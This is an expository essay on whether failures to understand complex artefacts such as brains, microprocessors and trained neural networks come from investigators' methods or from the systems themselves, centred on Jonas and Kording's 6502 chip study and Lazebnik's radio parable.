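# Whether methods or systems limit the scientific understanding of complex artefacts

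## What it means to understand an artefact, and why an attempt can fail

An artefact is a made thing. Some artefacts, such as computer chips, come from designers who chose every part and know what it is for. Others come from a search process that nobody steers in detail. For example, an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, gets its inner workings from automatic adjustment on large amounts of data. Researchers in several fields try to work out how an artefact functions by observing and experimenting on it, either because they lack the plans or because no plans ever existed.

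Researchers sometimes have all the data they could want about an artefact and still cannot say how it works. People disagree about why. The problem may be the techniques for getting and analysing data, or the concepts the researchers brought with them. Some people think the artefact itself has no workings simple enough for a person to grasp. The question may also be a bad one, with no answer in the form the researchers wanted. Researchers will build better techniques if they think those are the problem, but may reasonably give up if they blame the artefact.

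Brain researchers have had the same dispute. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, examined projects that tried to simulate the brain with abundant data and computing power, and that mostly led to disenchantment. He listed four possible explanations: the models may have the wrong parameters, they may fall below some threshold of complexity, the computers may be too weak, or researchers may be missing something fundamental that nobody has imagined. Anyone who picks one of the first three assumes that researchers already have the concepts they need. Schierwagen picks the last and then attributes the failure to the brain itself, which he thinks does not divide into parts that can be understood separately. That second step needs its own argument, because the missing thing could just as well be an idea that nobody has had yet.

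A mental model is the stock of concepts an investigator brings to the data, and it is different from a technique. Measuring the voltage on every wire of a chip is a technique. Knowing that chips contain adders, small circuits that add binary digits, is part of a mental model, and it gives the investigator something to look for in the voltages. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to an old chip and learned little about how it computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they wrote that had they known about adders "we could have searched for them". They thought this search would also require a good grasp of binary encoding and a way to control the inputs and outputs of one small region of the chip, so they would still have needed a technique as well as the concept.

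### Levels of description

Part of the trouble is the word "understand". David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT, held that a device that processes information needs to be explained at three levels. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all of these conditions. The second level covers how the device represents numbers and what algorithm it uses, for example decimal digits and the school rule of adding from the right and carrying. The third level is the physical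 machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register without sharing any of its hardware.

A one-bit adder is small enough to describe completely at each level. It takes two binary digits and the carry from the column on its right, and produces a sum digit and a carry for the column on its left. If the digits are 1 and 1 and the incoming carry is 0, it produces sum 0 and carry 1.

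As arithmetic, this is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Two is 10 in binary, so the sum bit in this column is 0 and the carry bit is 1. For any inputs a, b and c, the adder satisfies a + b + c = 2 × carry + sum.

Engineers can also describe it as logic gates, circuits that each turn input digits into an output digit by a fixed rule. An XOR gate gives 1 when its two inputs differ, an AND gate when both are 1, and an OR gate when at least one is. The usual design is:

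- sum = (a XOR b) XOR c
- carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

When the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, a XOR b is 0, and XORing that with the third input, 0, gives a sum of 0. The OR gate outputs a carry of 1 because a AND b is 1.

The gates are made of transistors, which work here as switches. A high voltage on one terminal lets current pass between the other two. A full adder can be built from nine NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. In one common design of a NAND gate, two transistors, each controlled by one input, sit in series between the output wire and ground, and another component holds the wire at a high voltage. When both inputs are high, both transistors let current through to ground and the wire's voltage drops. Otherwise, at least one transistor blocks the current and the wire stays high. A description at this level includes voltages and currents,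 but not the numbers being added.

Someone can know one of these descriptions without knowing the others. Suppose an investigator reads high voltages as 0 and low ones as 1, the reverse of what the designer intended. Every NAND gate then looks like a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0, and the gate diagram changes throughout. The circuit adds under either reading, because flipping all three inputs of an adder flips both of its outputs. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". The number of levels is not fixed at three either. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr counted four, with a separate one for an algorithm's commitment to particular mechanisms. A gate diagram arguably belongs there, between the school rule for carrying and the silicon.

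Marr thought that the top level mattered most and that brain scientists had neglected it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the structure of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He also thought that recording from single elements inside an ordinary computer would be unlikely to reveal what a given element was doing.

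### Tests of understanding

A full description at every level is a demanding standard, and researchers often look for something easier to check.

One possible test of whether someone understands an artefact is whether they can repair it. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) asked whether the methods of his own field, cell biology, could be used to fix a broken transistor radio. If a component is red in a working radio but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably fix the radio, even if the repairer has no idea what the component does. The same approach is nearly hopeless when several adjustable components have drifted out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections reveal the fault. A successful repair is therefore good evidence of understanding only if comparing parts could not have revealed the fault.

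Jonas and Kording describe another test, which is to know a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. For the adder, a table with eight rows would be enough, one for each combination of inputs. Somebody could fill in the table by trying all eight combinations, load it into a memory chip and replace the adder with that chip without noticing that the rows amount to addition. But a table for adding two 32-digit binary numbers needs 2<sup>64</sup> rows, about 18 billion billion, so making a substitute at that size requires knowing the rule.

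Marr applied a test of this kind to his own 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning motor skills. The theory treated the cerebellum as a large and simple memory. Marr came to find it disappointing, even if it was correct, because it gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm.

Predicting behaviour in new conditions seems closer to what most people mean by understanding, but a good simulator can do this without explaining the behaviour. The one Jonas and Kording used was faithful enough to run video games, yet it left them far from an account of how the chip works. Marr similarly complained that early artificial intelligence researchers treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, although often the only way to learn whether it could handle a particular case was to run it. Conversely, someone who knows the adder perfectly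 as arithmetic and as gates cannot predict what it will do when the chip overheats, because that requires knowledge of the transistors.

The remaining test is control. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) counts support for intervention among the main virtues of mechanistic explanations, which account for a phenomenon by the organised causal interactions of parts. Someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour has some idea of where to change it. But control and understanding can occur separately. People can turn down a radio without knowing which parts set its volume, and astronomers understand eclipses they cannot alter. So a claim that a method has failed to give understanding is hard to assess without knowing which test the method failed.

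### Nearly decomposable systems

Most of these tests are easier to pass when an investigator can divide the artefact into parts and study them separately. Explaining a whole by what each part contributes is called decomposition. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) sets out conditions under which this works. It defines a nearly decomposable system as one in which each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

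His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are well but imperfectly insulated, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at widely different temperatures, then after several hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days it is nearly even throughout the building. Once the temperature within each room is nearly even, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

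Simon also described this mathematically, using r<sub>ij</sub> for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is zero when the cubicles share no wall, large when they are neighbours in the same room, and small when a room wall stands between them. In a square table of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers all fall in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Near-decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and fewer systems qualify when ε is smaller.

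Adders on a chip fit the definition a little loosely. The influence of one column on the next is not weak, since flipping the digit on the carry wire between them changes the answer. But the carry is a single wire, and the next column depends only on its digit, not on how that digit was produced. An investigator can therefore work out one adder by itself and then understand a row of eight.

Simon observed that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all imaginable systems, yet common in nature. He explained this with a parable of two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things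 that arise step by step will therefore tend to consist of stable parts within parts.

Simon did not think this settled the matter. Complex systems without such a structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people have. The world may look orderly partly because people fail to notice the parts that lack this structure. Simon's explanation depends on both the investigator's limits and the system's structure, so it is hard to blame a failure of understanding wholly on either.

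### Neural networks and their interpretation

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. The number it passes on is its activation. Once the network is finished, its weights stay the same, but its activations change with every input.

Two units are enough to make the adder. The first receives a, b and c, each with weight 1, and outputs the carry, which is 1 if the total exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The second receives the same three digits with weight 1 and the first unit's output with weight −2. It outputs the sum digit, which is 1 if the total exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With inputs 1, 1 and 0, the first unit's total is 2, so the carry is 1. The second unit's total is 2 − 2 = 0, so the sum digit is 0. These units do the same arithmetic as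 before without an XOR gate.

A person can write those weights by hand because the rule for addition is known, but nobody can state the rule for most of what people want neural networks to do. Marr recalled that in the 1960s almost no one realised machine vision was difficult, and that even finding the edges of objects in an image proved hard, because edges that matter often do not show up as changes in brightness. Training avoids the need to state a rule. The network starts with random weights and processes examples, and a program repeatedly measures the error in its outputs and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose the layout, the data and the measure of error, but training produces the weights, which are unlabelled and number in the billions in a large language model. The parable of the watchmakers does not obviously apply, because training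 adjusts a complete network all at once and leaves no unfinished assembly that could fall apart.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it. They seldom lack data, because with access to the network they can read every weight and activation exactly. Williams and colleagues point out that observing inputs and outputs alone would not be enough, because many different algorithms can perform the same task (the gates and the two units above are a small example). They still want researchers to study behaviour, because odd errors and patterns of breakdown can help distinguish one algorithm from another, and researchers can identify a part's role only from its effects on what the whole network does.

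The most obvious parts of a network, its single units or neurons, often have no clear role, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are roughly properties of the input that the network represents and uses. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that a feature corresponds to a pattern of activation across many neurons, and that the patterns overlap so little that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Williams and colleagues note that some writers use "feature" for the pattern inside the network and others for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

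They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. On their view, a decomposition is good to the extent that it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and different purposes may call for different decompositions. If they are right, a search for the single correct decomposition could fail even with excellent techniques and a perfectly intelligible network, because there isn't one to find.

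## The case that methods are at fault: the radio and the microprocessor

One way to test whether a method is at fault for a failure is to try it on something people already understand. If it fails there too, the object can't be the reason. Two well-known papers criticize the methods of biology this way, one with a thought experiment about a radio and the other with a real experiment on a computer chip.

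### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and he thought they were growing more confused. They had also published more than 23,000 papers on p53, a protein that helps to suppress tumours, yet its function only seemed more mysterious. An older colleague told Lazebnik that every field he had watched went the same way, so Lazebnik began to suspect a common flaw in how biologists approach problems. His high school mathematics teacher had advised testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, and he chose a broken transistor radio as his test case. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as the molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

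*Can a biologist fix a radio?* describes imaginary biologists who know only that a radio should play music. They get funding for a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and look for the ones that malfunction. Somebody finds a wire whose loss stops the music, because it connects a long extendable metal object to everything else. The biologists name this object the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that a radio can play without it but needs a graphite object, and the two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

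Anyone who knows radios will guess that the two objects are aerials for different wavebands and that the switch selects the band. Every experimental result in the story is correct, but the biologists lack the idea of a waveband, so they cannot see why their question about which object matters more has no answer.

The biologists' catalogue of parts would help them fix a radio with a burnt-out component, but not one with several components that had drifted out of tune. Lazebnik was nearly certain that a trained repairman could fix the radio in either case, and he attributed the difference to language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram with arrows to everything else, and they write vaguely of a "balance" between proteins that seems to control whether a cell survives. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives quantities, such as the capacitance of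 each capacitor. Engineers can therefore calculate what a circuit should do and compare the result with what they measure. They can also recognise familiar modules, such as amplifiers, in the diagram of a device they have never seen.

Lazebnik expected his colleagues to object that cells are too complex for this. He replied that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. He also wrote that complexity is "inversely related to the degree of understanding", since the inside of his radio would overwhelm an average biologist but not an engineer. This goes too far as a definition, because neither the radio's hundred parts nor Simon's ε, which measures how weakly subsystems interact, depends on the observer. But Lazebnik needs only the weaker claim that a thing's apparent complexity is poor evidence about whether anyone could understand it, and the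 radio example supports that well.

Other colleagues might say that cells differ fundamentally from the things engineers study. Lazebnik compared such colleagues to the scientists who, two centuries earlier, had assumed that only a vital force in living things could produce urea. Those scientists were shocked when a chemist made it from inorganic ingredients.

The radio argument is only a story, and Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, which he jokingly blamed in part on a missing circuit diagram. The comparison also favours engineers, who have a good language for describing radios because they invented them. Nobody designed the cell, so an equally good language for cells may not exist.

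*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about brain research. One researcher puts an electrode cap on a computer's circuit board, others photograph its heat, another pushes a fine needle into the processor, and the last studies a hundred computers hit with a hammer. They all get correct results. The heat-camera group compares 25 working computers with 25 that have faulty disk controllers, and learns to diagnose the fault. The researcher with the needle finds a spot that responds to certain numbers and calls it a number area. But none of them can explain how the computer computes. Brown, who trained in engineering as well as neuroscience, thinks they should have asked what mechanism would reproduce the behaviour, rather than which regions are active during which tasks.

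Brown also wrote that an engineer understands a radio once they have traced its components and drawn its circuit diagram. The chip experiment casts doubt on this, because the experimenters had the complete circuit diagram from the start.

### A chip with nothing hidden

*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes Jonas and Kording's work as a real version of Brown's thought experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran the Atari video game system.

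A team called Visual6502 had already worked out the chip's wiring. They dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 overlapping images, and used software and hand labelling to identify 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. They inferred another 1,018 simpler transistors from the layout, which hold wires at a high voltage, like the extra component in the NAND gate described earlier. A simulator built from this map outputs the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

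Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* uses a chip because brain research faces a circular problem. Neuroscientists cannot tell whether their analysis methods will be useful because they lack the data, and they cannot tell whether the data will be useful because they have no way to test the methods. With the chip, they have all the data and know the answer the methods should find.

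Engineering students learn the correct explanation of how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch the right parts on and off. For an addition, these signals send numbers from the registers, which are one-byte stores, to an arithmetic unit made of adders and other circuits. The chip then stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this explanation.

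The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator ran about a thousand times slower than the real chip and had no joystick, so nobody played the games. Instead, the researchers recorded ten seconds of each game as it started up, which gave more than 250 frames of video per game.

### What the analyses found

Jonas and Kording had written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and they applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One of the resulting types consisted of transistors that work with the clock and retain a digit. Two others were mostly transistors that act as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. The transistors are physically all alike and differ only in where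 they sit in the circuit, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contains several kinds.

This result seems the most useful of them all, since knowing which parts store digits and which invert them is a start on a parts list, but it does not show what the parts do together. Biologists have been in a similar position with the worm *C. elegans*. Seol (2026) points out in *The Giant Hippocampus* that they have had its complete wiring diagram since 1986, but the diagram alone has never fully explained the worm's behaviour.

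Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after a lesion there. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
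| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. No transistor on the chip has a job specific to a game. They belong to circuits such as adders, which any program can use. The 186 still look like the discovery, because some of them seem to be needed only for *Donkey Kong* and others only for *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

The NAND gate shows how the illusion can arise. If the first of its two input transistors is stuck on, the output depends only on the second input. The gate then wrongly outputs 0 when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, but is correct for the other three input pairs. A game starts normally if that pair never occurs when the output matters. A transistor can therefore look like a *Donkey Kong* transistor because the start of *Donkey Kong* happens to produce the pair at such a moment and the starts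 of the other two games do not. With other games, or a longer recording, the list of special transistors would probably change.

Neuroscientists plot tuning curves, which show how often a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees. They call the neuron tuned if it fires most for certain values. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as firing, and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the pixel that the game had most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five as examples, and knew that none of the five was directly involved in setting brightness.

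Jonas and Kording thought the transistors' tuning to pixel brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game. Suppose a game runs one stretch of code while it draws a bright title and another while it draws a dark background. Any transistor that is busier during the first stretch will seem tuned to bright pixels, whatever its function.

A spike word is a record of which units in a group fire at the same moment. Jonas and Kording examined spike words in 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Any two of the transistors were at most weakly correlated, but assuming that they were all independent gave very bad predictions of how often many of them would switch together.

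Weak correlations between pairs can add up to strong correlation across a group. If 64 units vary equally and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, then the variance of the number active at once is 1 + 63ρ times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice in any one pair, yet it makes the variance about four times as large. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons, and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. The chip produces similar statistics with very simple interactions, so the pattern is weak evidence about what kind of system produced it.

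An electrode placed among neurons records a local field potential, the combined activity of many cells. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of nearby transistors in several regions of the 6502 chip. The averages looked much like brain recordings, with power that fell with frequency in roughly the same way and different rhythms in each region. The researchers had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies. Some neuroscientists treat the fall in power as a sign that the brain holds itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, and treat regional rhythms as a means of communication. Neither idea fits the chip, whose rhythms are by-products of repetitive computation.

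**Granger causality.** This method uses prediction to look for influence. To find out whether region X affects region Y, a researcher fits two models of Y's activity at time t:

- Y<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a<sub>p</sub>Y<sub>t−p</sub> + error
- Y<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a<sub>p</sub>Y<sub>t−p</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>X<sub>t−1</sub> + … + b<sub>p</sub>X<sub>t−p</sub> + error

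If the second model has a clearly smaller error, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions, with p = 20 past steps.

Some of the arrows were right. The registers do affect the accumulator, the register where the chip collects results, and the instruction decoder does affect the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But the method also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Such errors are unsurprising, because X can help to predict Y when some third thing drives first one and then the other. A researcher who did not already know the chip could not have told which arrows were correct.

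**Matrix factorisation.** For the last analysis Jonas and Kording used all 3,510 transistors at once. They put the activity into a table X with one row per transistor and one column per time step, and looked for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ WH

H contains six patterns of activity over time, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each transistor. No entry in W or H may be negative, and the computer adjusts the entries to make the total squared difference between X and WH as small as it can. The researchers chose six patterns because the results were easiest to interpret with six.

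They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. The comparison also required a list of named signals, which nobody has for the brain. The 6 patterns and 25 signals made 150 possible pairs, and the researchers said they were showing particularly interpretable ones.

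An essay quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016) judged that most of the analyses were "downright misleading" or trivial. This judgement is fair to most of them, though perhaps harsh on the wiring analysis. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, but were careful not to say that understanding it was impossible.

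### What follows from the failure

Jonas and Kording mostly argue that people should not expect methods that fail on a simple processor to succeed on a brain. A second possible conclusion is that when these methods fail on another system, their failure is only weak evidence that nobody can understand it, because they also failed on the 6502, which engineers understand at every level.

How strongly the methods' failure suggests that a system is beyond understanding depends on how often they fail on systems that people could understand. Suppose they fail on those systems with probability f, and always fail on systems that nobody could understand. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, and then sees the methods fail, should put the probability that the system is beyond understanding at 1/(1 + f). If the methods rarely fail on understandable systems, say f = 0.1, that probability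 is 91 per cent. If they usually fail, say f = 0.9, it is 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent that person started with.

The chip is a single case, so it cannot establish the value of f. But it makes a low value hard to believe, at least for these methods used in this way, because the chip was in some respects an easy subject. The data had no noise, the transistors were all of one kind, and the researchers could do any experiment they liked.

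The finding applies only to methods used in this way, and Jonas and Kording describe the study as a check on the "naïve use" of these approaches. They ran each analysis once or a few times and did not use the results to plan a second round of experiments, as a laboratory would. They also did not try every existing method (Medical Xpress, 2017). Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not show that a whole field would fail after decades of building specialised tools and theories. He is right, but his point supports the idea that methods are the limit, since he expects better tools and theories to succeed.

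Nobody ignorant of chips took part. Two people who already knew how the chip worked judged that the results fell short of a satisfying understanding. They had no score for understanding, so another judge could be more generous. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats the radio and the chip as evidence that the field needs a formal definition of reverse engineering, and proposes one. Under its definition, reproducing a circuit's inputs and outputs is not enough, because that captures which function the circuit computes but not how it computes it. The seven analyses would probably fall short by that standard too, since none of them gave even the function of the arithmetic unit.

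### What might have helped

Jonas and Kording suggest three improvements. The first is experiments that isolate one computation. Suppose a researcher could make the chip run a loop that only adds, and then the same loop with another operation in place of addition. If removing a transistor broke only the first loop, that transistor would probably be part of the adder or the circuitry that switches it on. The researcher would also need to exclude any other instruction that uses the adder, such as one that calculates a memory address. Designing the experiment well therefore requires some idea of what is inside the chip.

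Their second suggestion is better theories. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a formal, standard language, but the chip's wiring list is already written in one. The list was enough to build a perfect simulator, yet it did not make the chip's workings plain, so notation is not sufficient. Lazebnik's engineers also have a stock of familiar modules that they can recognise in an unfamiliar diagram. Seol likewise thinks that the study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, not data. Lewicki makes a similar point with astronomy. People had long catalogued the planets' movements, and Kepler had found laws that described them, before Newton explained them with concepts such as force and mass.

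Engineers who reconstruct chips for a living directly use such a stock. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing a chip's circuit from the hardware. One established technique is to compare photographs of the silicon with a library of known layouts for standard components, so that the investigator knows in advance what to look for. Understanding a chip is still hard, even with suitable concepts. Key results could be reproduced from only seven of the 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had published, and Karadağ and colleagues think that much analysis of recovered circuits relies on unrealistic assumptions.

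The third suggestion is better data analysis, especially methods that search for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. The chip is organised as parts within parts, from transistors to gates to adders to the arithmetic unit. Matrix factorisation gives six patterns on a single level and can only add them together, whereas a transistor's effect depends on what other transistors are doing. Even if it fitted the data perfectly, it would leave out the hierarchy. A method that looked for Simon's nearly independent blocks, and then for smaller blocks inside them, would at least be looking for the kind of structure the chip has.

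### Objections and replies

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains respond differently to the same situation on different occasions, have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and change their connections whenever they learn something. A processor can run any program, but in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware". He sees no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work for the other.

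Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but think they should make the chip easier to study. That is convincing for noise and changing connections, but less so for spare circuits. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, compares the chip with an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. Many of the effects were subtle, and destroying one area that researchers had thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often. The chip either draws its first frame or doesn't, so lesions may well be more informative in brains than they were in the 6502.

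A better reply to Sejnowski draws support from the differences he lists. Several measurements gave much the same results on the chip as they do on brains. If the two work in completely different ways, a researcher cannot learn much about how either works from measurements that look alike on both. The blog post *Testing our tools* (2016) uses this point against people who think that brains are nothing like digital computers. A digital machine produces brain-like data, so such data cannot show whether the brain is digital.

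A second complaint is that the games were poor experiments. They engaged nearly every part of the processor at once, and nobody could control what the chip did from moment to moment. Jonas and Kording admit this, but say they wanted a natural behaviour, of the kind many neuroscientists now prefer to study, and that nobody can yet load custom code into an animal. Benster thinks experimenters could do much better by stimulating parts directly. They could vary the voltages on one transistor and watch the result, then on a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then on small circuits such as adders. With the wiring diagram as well, they might reach a description that would satisfy an engineer.

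Recent work on processors suggests that controlling the experiment helps a great deal. In *ProcReverser* (2026), AI agents try to discover properties of a processor's internal design from outside, by running programs on it and taking measurements. *ProcReverser* tests this approach on two commercial processors and a configurable simulated one. The agents see far less of the chip than Jonas and Kording did, but they choose what it runs. Some properties can still be left undetermined because the signals are too weak or the results fit more than one explanation.

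A commenter on the web forum MetaFilter proposed damaging the game's program instead of the processor, as hackers have done since the 1970s to work out how programs function. This would be a better way to learn how *Donkey Kong* works, but only someone who knows that the chip runs a separate program would think to try it. Neuroscientists have no agreed equivalent of this distinction for the brain. If the games were poor experiments, the fault lies with the experimental technique or the mental model behind it, not with the chip. The complaint therefore counts against Jonas and Kording's particular tests, but not against the view that methods are at fault.

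The objection that the 6502 is a special case is harder to answer. A small team designed it in modules and understood the design before the chip was built. The experiment therefore shows that methods can miss a structure that exists, but it gives no reason to think that every system has one. Benster points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain. Jonas and Kording concede that if the brain is not simple, then guessing models and testing them may never converge on the right one. They add that neural networks had turned out hard to understand, and that the brain may be hard for the same reason if it learns in a similar way. The chip shows that the failure of these methods would be a bad reason to conclude that people can't understand artefacts that nobody designed, but it doesn't show that they can.

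The last objection is that the methods view cannot be refuted, because whenever a method fails, the view's defenders can say that a better one will come. *More than neurons* (2017), a blog post about an article in *The Atlantic*, quotes the neuroscientist John Krakauer complaining of colleagues who think that more of the same work will explain the mind in "the infinitely postponed future". Some responses to the chip study sound like faith. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science told Science News that tenacity would eventually lead to clarity. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said "I just can't believe that" about the possibility that people will never understand the brain.

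Krakauer objects to doing more of the same, which Jonas and Kording also reject. But the objection also applies to the promise of a new method, because no number of failures can contradict the claim that some method would work. A single success would refute the rival claim that no method would ever work, though no number of failures could prove it. Without a proof of impossibility, repeated failures can only change how confident people are in either claim.

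People who blame the methods can best defend their view by making a specific prediction. If they say only that a better method will come, nobody can test the claim, and the failures they want to explain support it no more than any other view. They could instead predict that investigators who know what an adder is, and can control the inputs to a small region of the chip, will find the adders. Somebody could check that in the simulator now. Jonas and Kording want researchers to use the chip in this way, to test ideas for understanding the brain before relying on them. Lazebnik's proposal is partly testable too. He expected that once biologists described a process in numbers, gaps between the calculated and measured values would point them to missing parts, as such gaps had led biochemists to new enzymes. If biologists wrote the equations and the gaps did not help them find missing parts, his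 diagnosis would look less plausible.

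## The case that the system itself resists explanation

The 6502 had modules to find because its designers put them there. An artefact that nobody designed may have no such parts, in which case neither better techniques nor better concepts would uncover them. Several researchers think brains or trained neural networks resist explanation for this kind of reason.

### Parts that developed together

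Around 1970 the ecologist Richard Levins classified systems as aggregate, composed or evolved. Schierwagen quotes his account of evolved systems, whose subsystems developed together and may have no obvious boundaries. An investigator can divide such a system in many ways, and "it is no longer obvious what the proper subsystems are". These subsystems may be physical parts, processes or something else.

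Trained networks fit this description. Training adjusts all the weights together, so each unit's weights come to suit what the other units do. An engineer can test an adder before connecting it to anything, but training never tests a unit alone. In the two-unit adder described earlier, the second unit's weight of −2 works only because the first unit outputs 1 for a carry. If the first unit output 2 instead, the right weight would be −1.

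Those two units are still easy to understand, so a whole can be explainable even when its parts depend on each other's details. Levins's point is also fairly modest, because a system without obvious subsystems may still have subsystems that take work to find. Researchers who look for features spread across many neurons hope to find such subsystems.

### Rosen's definition of a complex system

Schierwagen draws a much stronger conclusion, that brain researchers must stop assuming they can understand the brain by taking it apart. His argument runs roughly as follows:

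1. Brain researchers assume that they can divide a capacity such as vision into smaller capacities, divide the brain into parts, and match each smaller capacity to a part.
2. In real brains the match fails. One function often involves many scattered parts, and one part often serves several functions.
3. Researchers cannot work back from a system's activity to its organisation, because many different organisations could produce the same activity.
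4. Some systems are complex in a special sense defined by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, and such a system loses its essential nature when someone takes it apart.
5. The brain is complex in Rosen's sense.
6. Taking the brain apart and rebuilding it from the parts therefore cannot lead to understanding.

He writes the assumption in step 1 as a formula:

P(S) = P<sub>1</sub>(S<sub>1</sub>) ∧ P<sub>2</sub>(S<sub>2</sub>) ∧ … ∧ P<sub>m</sub>(S<sub>m</sub>)

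In the formula Schierwagen uses, the system S has the capacity P exactly when each part S<sub>j</sub> has its own property P<sub>j</sub>. This is a very demanding version of decomposition, and even an adder fails it. Nine unconnected NAND gates each have the right property, but together they do not add. Schierwagen does say that an analysis must specify the order in which the smaller capacities operate, but the formula omits both this order and the wiring. Engineers explain the adder by its parts and their connections, so someone can reject the formula and still accept explanations of that kind.

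Schierwagen supports step 2 with the example of cortical columns. Many neuroscientists believed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of repeated columns that all perform much the same basic computation. Nobody has found the circuit that performs it or a genetic mechanism that builds a column, and the types and density of neurons per column differ between species. This is good evidence against columns as the brain's building blocks. Some neuroscientists responded by describing the cortex as a large network of diverse elements, which Schierwagen regards as a plea to carry on as before. But the column hypothesis would also have failed if the brain had different building blocks and researchers had guessed wrong.

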